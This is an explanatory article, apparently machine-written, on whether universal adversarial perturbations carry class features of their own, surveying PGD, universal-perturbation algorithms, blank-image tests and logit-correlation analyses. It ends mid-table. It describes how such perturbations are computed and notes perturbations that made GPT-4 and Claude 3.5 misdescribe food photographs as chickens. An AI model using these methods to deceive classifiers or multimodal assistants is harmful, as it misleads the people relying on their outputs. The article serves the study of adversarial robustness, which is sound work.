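# Do adversarial perturbations carry class features of their own, without the image?

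## What is a universal perturbation, and what would it mean for it to carry a class?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Researchers have studied the effect mostly on photographs, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. They usually compute a new perturbation for each picture, but since 2016 they have also known of universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that each cause a network to misclassify most pictures. A pattern that works on photographs of both a dog and a bridge cannot depend much on the details of either. Some researchers therefore suspect that the pattern itself contains something the network classifies as, say, "sea lion", whatever picture lies underneath. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly on what it means for a pattern to contain a class.

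### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. Many programs rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a step of 1 becomes 1/255.

A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and its last layer produces one score for every class on a fixed list. The score of a class is its logit, and the scores of all classes together form the logit vector. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, normally choose among 1,000 classes, so their logit vector has 1,000 entries. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. (A further function, softmax, turns logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order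 and so never changes the label.)

Such a network has no output for "none of these". It labels even static or a plain grey square, because one logit is always highest. The label records only which logit that is. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that all 1,000 logits, not just the highest, describe how a network responds to an input.

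Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust them. Most attacks start from the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.

### Small changes and their limits

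Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They got AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to label randomly chosen pictures of different things as "ostrich" using changes that are hard to see. Random noise is far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still labelled correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 caused every digit to be mislabelled.

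In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes are enough, using a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value shifts by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The total grows with n, while the shift per pixel stays tiny. For a picture of 150,528 values and an ε of 10/255, the score rises by about 5,900m. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, and if all weights had equal size, they would typically change the score by about 15m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

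Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, here either ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, a few pixels may change a lot if the rest change little. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to the same maximum, however many pixels change (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). For example, a limit of 10/255 lets each colour value move by at most 10 of its 255 steps, about 4% of the range.

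The usual way to find a strong perturbation within such a limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a little random noise within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
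3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Where the total change exceeds the limit, cut it back to the limit (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the right label and Π for the cutting back, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

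The procedure as written is untargeted, meaning it pushes the image away from the correct label and accepts whatever label results. A targeted version picks a class in advance and lowers the loss for that class, as Szegedy and colleagues did to make a network label images as ostriches. The distinction matters for class features because an untargeted perturbation can succeed just by destroying the evidence for the correct class, while a targeted one has to make the network predict a particular class.

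### One pattern for most images

The perturbations described so far are image-specific. Each belongs to one picture, and the next picture needs a new computation with access to the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a single pattern v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here k(x) is the label the network gives to x, and the probability is taken over natural images. The number ξ limits the pattern's size, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail.

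The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If an image keeps its label when v is added, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that would alter the label, adds it to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary. It repeats passes through the set until v changes enough labels. They used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and tested each perturbation on 50,000 validation images not used to compute it. On the 0–255 scale, they allowed an ℓ∞ norm of 10 or an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, while an average image has norms of about 250 and 50,000. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changes each color value by about 5.

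The fooling ratio, the share of validation images whose label changed, was high for all six networks:

| Network | ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | ℓ∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Random patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, so the size of a universal perturbation cannot explain its effect. The algorithm also needed few images. A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from 500 images, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels. Each network also has more than one such pattern. Shuffling the order of the images produced different patterns, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 between any two (identical patterns would score 1).

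Later methods raised the fooling ratio. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists 97.4% on VGG-16, where the original algorithm had reached 78.3%. Research has also moved beyond classifiers, and *LAMP* (2026) applies universal perturbations to language models that take in several images at once.

Many of the newer methods adapt PGD. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi et al., 2018) describes replacing the loss on one image with the average loss over many, using a fresh random batch at each step if the collection is large. The image-specific parts of the gradient then tend to average out, leaving the parts that help on most images. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method works similarly, with 1,000 rounds on batches of 32 images, and can aim the perturbation at a class the researcher chooses.

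The plain fooling ratio doesn't measure how often such a targeted pattern produces its target class. The targeted fooling ratio does, because it counts only images that end up in that class. The two ratios can differ widely. When Zhang and colleagues aimed a pattern at "sea lion" on AlexNet, the network mislabelled 90.5% of the images but called only 49.4% of them sea lions. Fooling ratios from different papers are also not always comparable. The 90.5% is the share of images with wrong labels, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted images whose labels changed. If a network already mislabels a quarter of clean photographs, a pattern of all zeros would score 25% by the first count and 0% by the second.

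Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not aim their patterns at any chosen label, yet the perturbed images tended to take on the same few labels. The researchers drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images took on under the pattern. The graph fell into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows led to a single "dominant label". Perhaps the pattern contains something of those classes. The researchers instead guessed that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a push out of almost any other region tends to land in them. Their guess fits a geometric account of universal perturbations, in which a pattern works because its direction crosses many boundaries between classes and does not need to contain features of any class.

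### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the word "feature" a precise meaning that part of this literature uses. In the simplest case, with two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The paper's example is a function that measures how "furry" an image is, but f need not correspond to anything a person has a word for.

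A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has done its worst to every image within the size limit:

E[ min over allowed r of y · f(x + r) ] ≥ γ.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps predict the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. For example, if y · f(x) averages 0.4 and the worst allowed perturbation lowers that average to 0.3, the feature is robust. If the perturbation lowers it to −0.2, the feature is non-robust, because it now indicates the wrong class on average.

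For a linear feature, an adversary under an ℓ∞ limit of ε can lower y · f(x) by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the same quantity as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. A feature that combines weak evidence from many pixels can therefore be both useful and fragile. Robustness also depends on ε, so a feature that survives changes of 2/255 may fail at 10/255.

These definitions don't mention human sight, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. The definitions also have a loophole, because the sum of a robust, useful quantity and a fragile, useless one can count as a useful non-robust feature even though everything useful in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues rely on their training experiments, in which networks learned from perturbed and seemingly mislabelled photographs, to rule out such constructions. *Adversarial Examples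 Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives a stricter definition, under which a feature is truly useful only if it helps across several ways of learning, not just in training on labelled images.

A perturbation may also use no feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for them.

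### Four meanings of "carrying a class"

Zhang and colleagues made the strongest version of the claim in 2020, that universal perturbations are features and images behave like noise to them. Ilyas and colleagues use "features" differently, to mean properties of the data that predict a label. "The perturbation carries class features" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

Carrying a class can mean that the network assigns the class to the perturbation alone. To test this, one shows the network the perturbation on a blank image and reads the logits. Because a network assigns a label to any input, the result means little until one compares it with the logits for the blank image alone.

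A stronger claim is that the pattern affects the logits more than a photograph does. To test this, the researcher adds the pattern to a photograph and compares the influence of each on the logits.

Saying that a pattern contains "sea lion" may also mean that it has features of real sea lions, not just whatever raises one network's sea lion logit. If such patterns do have these features, a new network should be able to learn the class from them. The test, called learning from perturbations, is to train a new network on perturbed inputs labelled with the target class and then evaluate it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

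Lastly, the claim can be that the pattern is semantic, meaning that a person can recognise the class in it, perhaps with the contrast turned up.

Even a very simple classifier can assign a class to a perturbation that is too weak to change its classification of a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Suppose a positive score means 7. The best perturbation towards 7 is the same for every picture and adds the same amount to every score. Suppose that amount is 2 and a blank image scores 0. The perturbation alone then scores 2, so the classifier labels it a 7. Adding it to a clear 3 that scores −5 gives −3, so the classifier still labels the picture a 3. In the actual experiment, the perturbations were strong enough to raise the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet the researchers say a person would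 not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s.

In a deep network, the logits of a sum are not the sum of the logits, so a pattern's effect on a photograph can differ from its effect alone. A pattern might change a photograph's label by suppressing the evidence for what the photograph shows, yet produce no definite label on a blank image. A pattern that exploits a network's blind spot could get the sea lion label both alone and on photographs, but a new network trained on it might still learn nothing about sea lions. Conversely, thousands of patterns might each be too weak to get a label alone but share a regularity that a new network learns in training.

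## What does a classifier see when the perturbation is shown on a blank image?

The most direct way to test whether a network assigns a class to a perturbation is to show it the perturbation on a blank image. If the network still classifies it as "sea lion", the label can't have come from a photograph, but it might have come from how the network tends to classify blank images.

### How the test works

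1. Choose a blank input, for example a picture in which every colour value is 128 (mid-grey).
2. Run it through the network and record the whole logit vector.
3. Add the perturbation at the size it has in the attack, say up to 10 of the 255 steps, and cut off any value below 0 or above 255.
4. Run the result through the network and record the logits again.
5. Subtract the old logits from the new ones.
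6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with random patterns of the same size.

With b for the blank, v for the perturbation and L for the logit vector, step 5 computes

d = L(b + v) − L(b).

If the perturbation carries the target class in this sense, the target's entry in d should stand out from the other entries and from the values that random patterns produce. Some researchers feed the network the perturbation alone, which is equivalent to using an all-zero blank image.

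Papers often report only the label and its softmax probability, or "confidence". This probability depends on the gaps between logits and quickly approaches 100% as the top logit's lead grows. In a ten-class network where the other nine logits are equal, a lead of a little over 12 is enough for the confidence to round to 100.00%. We therefore can't infer much from 100% confidence on a blank image about how much contrary evidence the pattern could overcome.

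### Perturbations trained without photographs

*Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* describes a targeted universal perturbation that Zhang, Benz and colleagues trained on plain white images instead of their usual photographs. The target class was "sea lion" and the network was VGG19. When they fed VGG19 the perturbation alone, "sea lion" had the highest logit. The perturbation also looked similar to those they had trained on photographs.

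The perturbation almost never made VGG19 predict "sea lion" when added to real photographs. Its targeted fooling ratio was 0.1%, against 72.3% for a perturbation trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. About one in a thousand ImageNet test images shows a sea lion, so VGG19 would score roughly 0.1% with no perturbation. The plain fooling ratio was 37.0%, but this includes photographs that VGG19 mislabels even when they are clean.

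Zhang and colleagues put the failure down to the empty background, since nothing in training forced the pattern to withstand a picture. One can go a little further. White images are all identical, so averaging over a batch of them changes nothing, and the result is really an image-specific perturbation for one white picture. The loss may matter too. In the main paper, Zhang and colleagues mostly minimise

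max( highest other logit − target logit, −κ ),

with κ set to 10. The loss stops falling once the target leads by 10 logits. If they used it here as well, training had no reason to strengthen the pattern after "sea lion" led by 10 on white, even if photographs would have required far more.

They also trained a perturbation with Gaussian noise as the background, again with "sea lion" as the target. When the classifier was given this perturbation alone, its highest logit was for "zebra", which they attribute to the perturbation's stripe-like pattern. The targeted fooling ratio on photographs was 0.0%. They don't report whether the perturbation produced "sea lion" on the noise used in training, so it is unclear whether the training failed or found something that works only on noise. Either way, the result shows that a perturbation trained for a target class is not always classified as that class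 when shown alone.

Perturbations made without any training images can still be strong. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports a mean fooling ratio of 69.24% for such perturbations on the attacked networks. But the method is untargeted and is designed to raise the activations in every layer, which can disrupt the processing of a photograph without pushing the prediction towards any chosen class.

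### Perturbations that keep their label

In *Benign Adversarial Attack*, Sang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) computed one universal perturbation for each class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The classifier predicted a perturbation's target class when it was added to ordinary images, and did so with 100.00% confidence when it was added to a blank image. They conclude that the perturbations provide features that work with or without an image.

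The paper does not give the colour of the blank image, its label before any pattern was added, or any result for random patterns. Using ten targets partly makes up for this. If the network labels every blank image a cat, that could explain a success with the cat pattern, but not with the other nine.

In Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, the response to the perturbation alone is part of the training objective. Their algorithm looks for a pattern whose logits on its own resemble the logits of the same pattern on a photograph, measured by the angle between the two vectors. They choose no target class. On ImageNet networks, with changes of at most 10/255, they obtained these results:

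| Network | Training pictures | Label of the pattern alone | Confidence | Photographs given the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet | sock | 99.95% | 84.11% |
| VGG16 | COCO | church | 99.67% | 85.18% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | common iguana | 100.00% | 92.93% |
| VGG19 | COCO | common iguana | 100.00% | 87.89% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | theater curtain | 99.45% | 84.40% |
| ResNet-152 | COCO | theater curtain | 99.58% | 84.31% |
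| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | carton | 93.93% | 77.51% |
| DenseNet-121 | COCO | theater curtain | 99.15% | 74.30% |

The algorithm optimises for the pattern on its own to get the same label as the perturbed photographs, so this agreement is not an independent discovery. Ye and colleagues' discovery is that such small patterns exist.

VGG19 assigned a definite class to both the iguana pattern and the white-trained sea lion pattern when each was shown alone. On photographs, one pattern produced its class about 93% of the time and the other about 0.1%. No one could tell from the standalone labels alone which pattern had the higher rate.

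Image-specific perturbations do worse on their own. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, computed untargeted perturbations for 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They expected each perturbation to resemble a negative of the object in the photograph, since it works by subtracting evidence for the right class. So they reversed its sign, rescaled it to match the mean and variance of ordinary pictures, halved it and had VGG16 choose among the 20 classes. With perturbations from a single ResNet-50, VGG16 chose the photograph's class about 5% of the time, which is chance. When they averaged perturbations from 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of each photograph per network, the rate rose to 56% for one attack method and 38% for two others.

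Averaging thus brought out class information that VGG16 could not detect in a single perturbation. But VGG16 was not the network under attack, so the 5% doesn't show how ResNet-50 would have classified its own perturbations. The stretching also matters because it made the input much stronger than the perturbation used in the attack.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

There is no particular reason to keep a pattern small when it is shown without a photograph. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that look like noise to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects (described in Borji and Lin, 2019, *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*). These "fooling images" can use the full range of every pixel. Confident labels for patterns alone are therefore neither new nor specific to universal perturbations.

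*Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (Karagounis, 2024) offers some evidence on whether such an image still works when it is scaled down and added to a photograph. Karagounis trained a second network to generate, for any ImageNet class, an image that the classifier assigns to that class. He then scaled these images down and added them to 1,000 photographs. With VGG16 and changes of at most 10 of the 255 steps, he reports a fooling rate of 0.3, presumably meaning 30%. At 35 steps, the rate was 94.5%.

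Karagounis's images did have an effect, but they needed much more contrast than the original universal perturbations, which already fooled VGG16 on most photographs at 10 steps. This fits the white-background result. In both cases, the pattern was trained to produce a label without a photograph and was weak on photographs at the usual size.

### What networks answer when there is nothing to see

Networks give some labels to empty or random inputs far more often than others. Menn and colleagues came across this when networks labelled their CIFAR-10 perturbations for cats "cat", although they could hardly make out any contours in them. So they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images, and gave 100 noise images to each of four CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 to each of four ImageNet networks.

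| Network | Trained on | Labels for pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | cat 100% |
| DiaResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | cat 77%, bird 23% |
| PyramidNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | cat 95%, bird 5% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | bird 100% |
| BN-Inception | ImageNet | chain mail 99.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | prayer rug 93.6%, chain mail 6.0% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | doormat 98.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | window screen 78.8%, jean 13.7% |

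For the CIFAR-10 networks, Menn and colleagues suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that the networks assign anything hard to identify to these classes. The ImageNet favourites all have simple geometric structure, such as grids and squares, and may be defaults that the network keeps unless it finds further evidence. Both explanations are guesses. Whether or not they are right, a perturbation aimed at "cat" could pass a blank-image test on DenseNet-40 without containing anything catlike, because the network also classifies noise as "cat".

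These default labels apparently don't explain the dominant patterns of Ye and colleagues. On VGG16, noise gave "doormat", while the patterns gave "sock" and "church". On DenseNet-121, noise gave "prayer rug", while the patterns gave "carton" and "theater curtain". The comparison is imperfect because the two groups took their networks from different software libraries, so the trained weights may differ.

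Borji and Lin studied the same tendency on a larger scale. They gave a million white-noise images to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and it labelled most of them "8". They then averaged the images that received each label. A person can easily make out the digit in the averages for 0 to 7. When given the averages as inputs, the network labelled all of them correctly except the one for 8, which it labelled "2".

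Next they mixed the averages into other images to push the classifier towards a chosen digit. At one setting, this moved real digits to the chosen class 21% of the time, where chance is 10%, and moved noise there almost every time. The averages are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense, because they were made without gradients, but the experiment clearly shows the problem with blank images, which is that the same added pattern changes the label far more easily when the input has no digit in it.

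Their ImageNet results are even more lopsided. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each assigned all of a million noise images with some added structure to a single class. ResNet-152 assigned none of the images to 564 of its 1,000 classes. Some of the imbalance may come from a size mismatch, since the images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks had trained on 224 by 224.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a network has only three classes and a perturbation always lowers the score for "doormat" by 1, raises "sea lion" by 6 and lowers "bridge" by 1.

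| Input | Doormat | Sea lion | Bridge | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3 | 1 | 0 | doormat |
| Blank image + perturbation | 2 | 7 | −1 | sea lion |
| Blank image + random pattern | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | sea lion |
| Photograph of a bridge | 1 | 0 | 16 | bridge |
| Photograph + perturbation | 0 | 6 | 15 | bridge |

Adding the perturbation to the blank image moves "sea lion" from 2 logits behind the leading class to 5 ahead, with a confidence of 99.3%. Adding it to the photograph moves "sea lion" from 16 logits behind to 9 behind. The relative gain is 7 logits in both cases, which is enough to make "sea lion" the top class on the blank image but less than half of what the photograph requires.

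The random pattern also makes the classifier label the blank image "sea lion", but it raises the "sea lion" logit by only 2.5. The perturbation raises it nearly three times as much, which is some evidence that it affects "sea lion" in particular. Comparing only the labels would miss this difference.

In a real deep network, the effect would also vary with the image the pattern is added to. The sea lion pattern trained on white could have failed on photographs because its effect stayed the same but was too small, as in the example, or because the photographs destroyed the effect. Its standalone label and its targeted fooling ratio fit either explanation. Telling them apart would require comparing how much the pattern changes the sea lion logit on white and on photographs.

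### Controls for a fair test

Testing on a single blank colour is not enough, because white and black lie at the ends of the pixel range, where clipping removes part of the perturbation. For example, a pattern made of equal numbers of +10s and −10s stays intact on mid-grey. On white, the +10s would push values above 255, so they are clipped and only the −10s remain. The result is a slightly darker image with the same pattern at half strength. On black, the −10s are clipped instead, which leaves the image slightly brighter and the pattern again at half strength.

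If the program does not clip, the network receives values such as 265, which no stored photograph contains. The training algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published limits the perturbation but has no step that clips the sum. Menn and colleagues deliberately computed their perturbations without clipping, because clipping would have affected how recognisable the perturbations were. Clipping and not clipping are both defensible if the researcher states the choice and applies it to the random patterns as well.

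Normalisation also means that "the perturbation alone" can refer to two quite different inputs. Before a picture enters the network, most programs subtract the average colour of the training data and divide by its spread. An input of all zeros is therefore black if the zeros go in before this step, but the average colour, a dull grey, if they go in after it. For common ImageNet networks, normalisation turns black into about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the three colour channels. Papers also print a brightened version of the perturbation so that readers can see the pattern. Mapping values from −10 to 10 onto the range from 0 to 255 multiplies the contrast by almost 13, so we can learn little about the perturbation at its real size from a network's label for the brightened image.

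Random patterns used as controls need the same largest pixel change as the perturbation and, ideally, the same ℓ2 norm. When Menn and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value in photographs up or down by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy of four networks stayed at 81.8%. Their averaged perturbations, scaled to the same size, reduced it to between 13.2% and 19.7%, depending on the attack. Random noise is still a lenient control for a blank-image test, because it has no stripes or shapes and a network may respond to any structure. Mirrored or scrambled copies of the perturbation, or perturbations aimed at other classes, would be stricter controls.

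Using many target classes allows those stricter comparisons and prevents one favoured class from deciding the result. The test is then whether each pattern raises its own target's score more than the other patterns do. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) gives an example on ordinary pictures. It targets each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and compares the success rates with those of random patterns. Almost imperceptible perturbations reached their target more than 80% of the time, far more often than the random ones. For blank images, Sang and colleagues used the ten targets but reported no results for random patterns, while Zhang and colleagues described the white-background result only for "sea lion".

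### Vision transformers, CLIP and multimodal models

Nearly all of these results come from convolutional networks, which build their response from small neighbouring patches of the picture. Universal perturbations also work on vision transformers, which relate patches across the whole picture from the first layer. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) reports fooling ratios of 92.5%, 83.5% and 85.6% on three sizes of the transformer DeiT when the perturbations are added to photographs. But blank-image tests with proper controls are hard to find for transformers. They are also hard to find for newer models that combine pictures and text, including in work from 2025 and 2026.

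CLIP would need a modified test because it classifies a picture by converting it and a list of user-supplied descriptions into vectors, then choosing the closest description. Its answer for a blank image therefore depends on the list. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) show how much the list can matter. They added an untargeted universal perturbation to pictures from seven datasets and classified each set with its own list of classes. CLIP labelled 87.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures "ship" and 99.2% of those from the related set CIFAR-100 "ray". For a set of scenes, the most common answer was "cheese factory", at 30.7%. On ImageNet it was "jay", at only 18.0%.

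The pictures changed along with the lists, so the lists may not account for all of the variation. Putting the perturbation on the same grey square and changing only the list would show whether the list alone can turn "ship" into "ray". Adding "a plain grey picture" to every list would also give CLIP an answer that ordinary classifiers lack.

Multimodal chat models can describe an image as blank, so a positive result on a blank image would be more convincing from them than from a classifier with a fixed list of classes. The published demonstrations use photographs. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), perturbations aimed at one concept made GPT-4 describe a pizza as "three chickens behind a wire fence". Claude 3.5 described a perturbed bread roll as a speckled hen in what seemed to be a wire cage. The perturbation alone may produce both the chickens and the wire, or the models may report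 a bird only when the perturbation is combined with the round shapes of the food. Showing the models the same perturbations on a plain grey square would help to decide between these explanations.

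## When a perturbation is added to a photograph, which of the two decides the label?

Unlike a blank image, a photograph has features of its own that can influence the label. Zhang and colleagues claimed in 2020 that images behave like noise to universal perturbations. They based this claim on a method for comparing how much the photograph and the perturbation each influence the logits.

### Three runs and two correlations

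Zhang and colleagues run the network on an image a, on a second input b and on the sum c = a + b. This gives three logit vectors, La, Lb and Lc. They then calculate how closely Lc follows each of the other two, using the Pearson correlation

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σX · σY).

Here, cov is the covariance, which is large when the same classes score above average in both vectors, and σ is the standard deviation of a vector's entries. The correlation is 1 when the two vectors rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Zhang and colleagues treat the input with the higher correlation as contributing more to the sum.

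The input added to a photograph can be anything, including another photograph. The paper's first example is the sum of two ImageNet photographs. VGG19's logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.19 with its logits for the first photograph and 0.88 with its logits for the second. It labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label it gave the second photograph alone.

They repeated this with 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the sum kept the label of one of the two, and choosing the photograph with the higher correlation gave the right label 96% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 in these pairs and the lower one 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum a label that neither photograph had, and the averages were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33. The correlations therefore predict well which photograph's label the sum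 keeps, if it keeps either, but this check did not include perturbations.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 pixel-value steps, to a photograph. The logits of the noisy photograph had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph, but correlated only weakly with those of the noise alone. Zhang and colleagues say an input behaves like noise when it contributes little to the logits of the sum and leaves the other input's logits mostly intact.

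### A lorikeet with six different inputs

The fullest example is in the supplement, where Zhang and colleagues added six inputs in turn to a photograph of a lorikeet, a small parrot. VGG19 labelled the clean photograph correctly with 100.00% confidence. The target class was "sea lion".

| Added input | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the added input | Label of the sum (confidence) |
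|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | 0.88 | 0.41 | lorikeet (97.86%) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet (99.98%) |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier (6.19%) |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion (100.00%) |
| Image-specific, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw (50.09%) |
| Image-specific, targeted | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion (8.39%) |

With the targeted universal perturbation added, the logits are almost the same as for the perturbation alone and show little trace of the lorikeet. This is the basis for the claim that universal perturbations contain features and images behave like noise to them. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, a short version of the study, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) word the claim more cautiously at one point, writing that the perturbations "behave like features". The logits support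 that wording better, since they record only one network's response.

The image-specific perturbations gave nearly the opposite result. The logits stayed closer to the photograph's than to the perturbation's, yet the label changed. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image and damages the image's features more than random noise does.

These cases also show a limit of the method, because the image with the higher correlation does not always determine the label. With the targeted image-specific perturbation, the photograph has the higher correlation, so the rule that worked for pairs of photographs would predict "lorikeet", but the network chose "sea lion". With the untargeted one, the correlation with the photograph was 0.95, but the network chose "macaw", another parrot. A similar class can overtake the right one while most of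 the 1,000 logits hardly change. Untargeted image-specific perturbations also changed the label of a space shuttle to "airliner" and that of a water tower to "beacon", even though the correlations with the clean photographs were 0.94 and 0.98.

The comparison is also uneven, because the targeted universal perturbations reached their class with at least 99.99% confidence on all three photographs, while the targeted image-specific ones reached only 7% to 12%. Image-specific attacks can usually achieve much higher confidence than that. A stronger one might have moved the logits further from those of the photograph, so part of the contrast may come from the difference in attack strength.

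Still, there is good reason to expect image-specific and universal perturbations to differ. An image-specific perturbation can use what its image already contains, whereas a universal one has to work regardless of the image. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) makes the related point that computing a targeted perturbation over many images makes regular, class-like patterns more likely.

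The claim that image-specific perturbations have no features of their own is probably too strong. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn and colleagues recovered some class information by averaging perturbations from 270 networks. They report tiger-like traits in the averaged perturbations that change the label from Siamese cat to tiger. But they deliberately chose similar classes, because with dissimilar ones, such as a car and a snake, different networks make the change in different ways and the features tend to cancel out in the average. They also give the example of adding a crest to turn a hen into a cock. A crest is a real feature of cocks, but adding one is of little use unless the image already contains a hen. Image-specific perturbations may therefore contain class features and still depend on their image.

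### What if the logits simply added up?

A photograph's influence can look small just because the perturbation's logits are much larger. To find out whether more than that is going on, we can work out what the correlations would be if the network simply added the two logit vectors, so that Lc = La + Lb. Assume also that La and Lb are uncorrelated. The variance of Lc is then σa² + σb², and its covariance with La is σa². The correlations are

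r(La, Lc) = σa / √(σa² + σb²) and r(Lb, Lc) = σb / √(σa² + σb²),

and their squares sum to 1. If the perturbation has a correlation of 0.95 with the sum, the photograph should have one of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. The lorikeet had 0.06.

The table applies the same calculation to other pairs from the paper and its supplement.

| Inputs | Network | Higher correlation | Lower correlation if logits add | Lower correlation found |
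|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorikeet + universal "sea lion" | VGG19 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Space shuttle + universal "sea lion" | ResNet-152 | 0.91 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Water tower + universal "fig" | AlexNet | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Lorikeet + macaque | VGG19 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Water tower + rickshaw | AlexNet | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Wood rabbit + another photograph | VGG19 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

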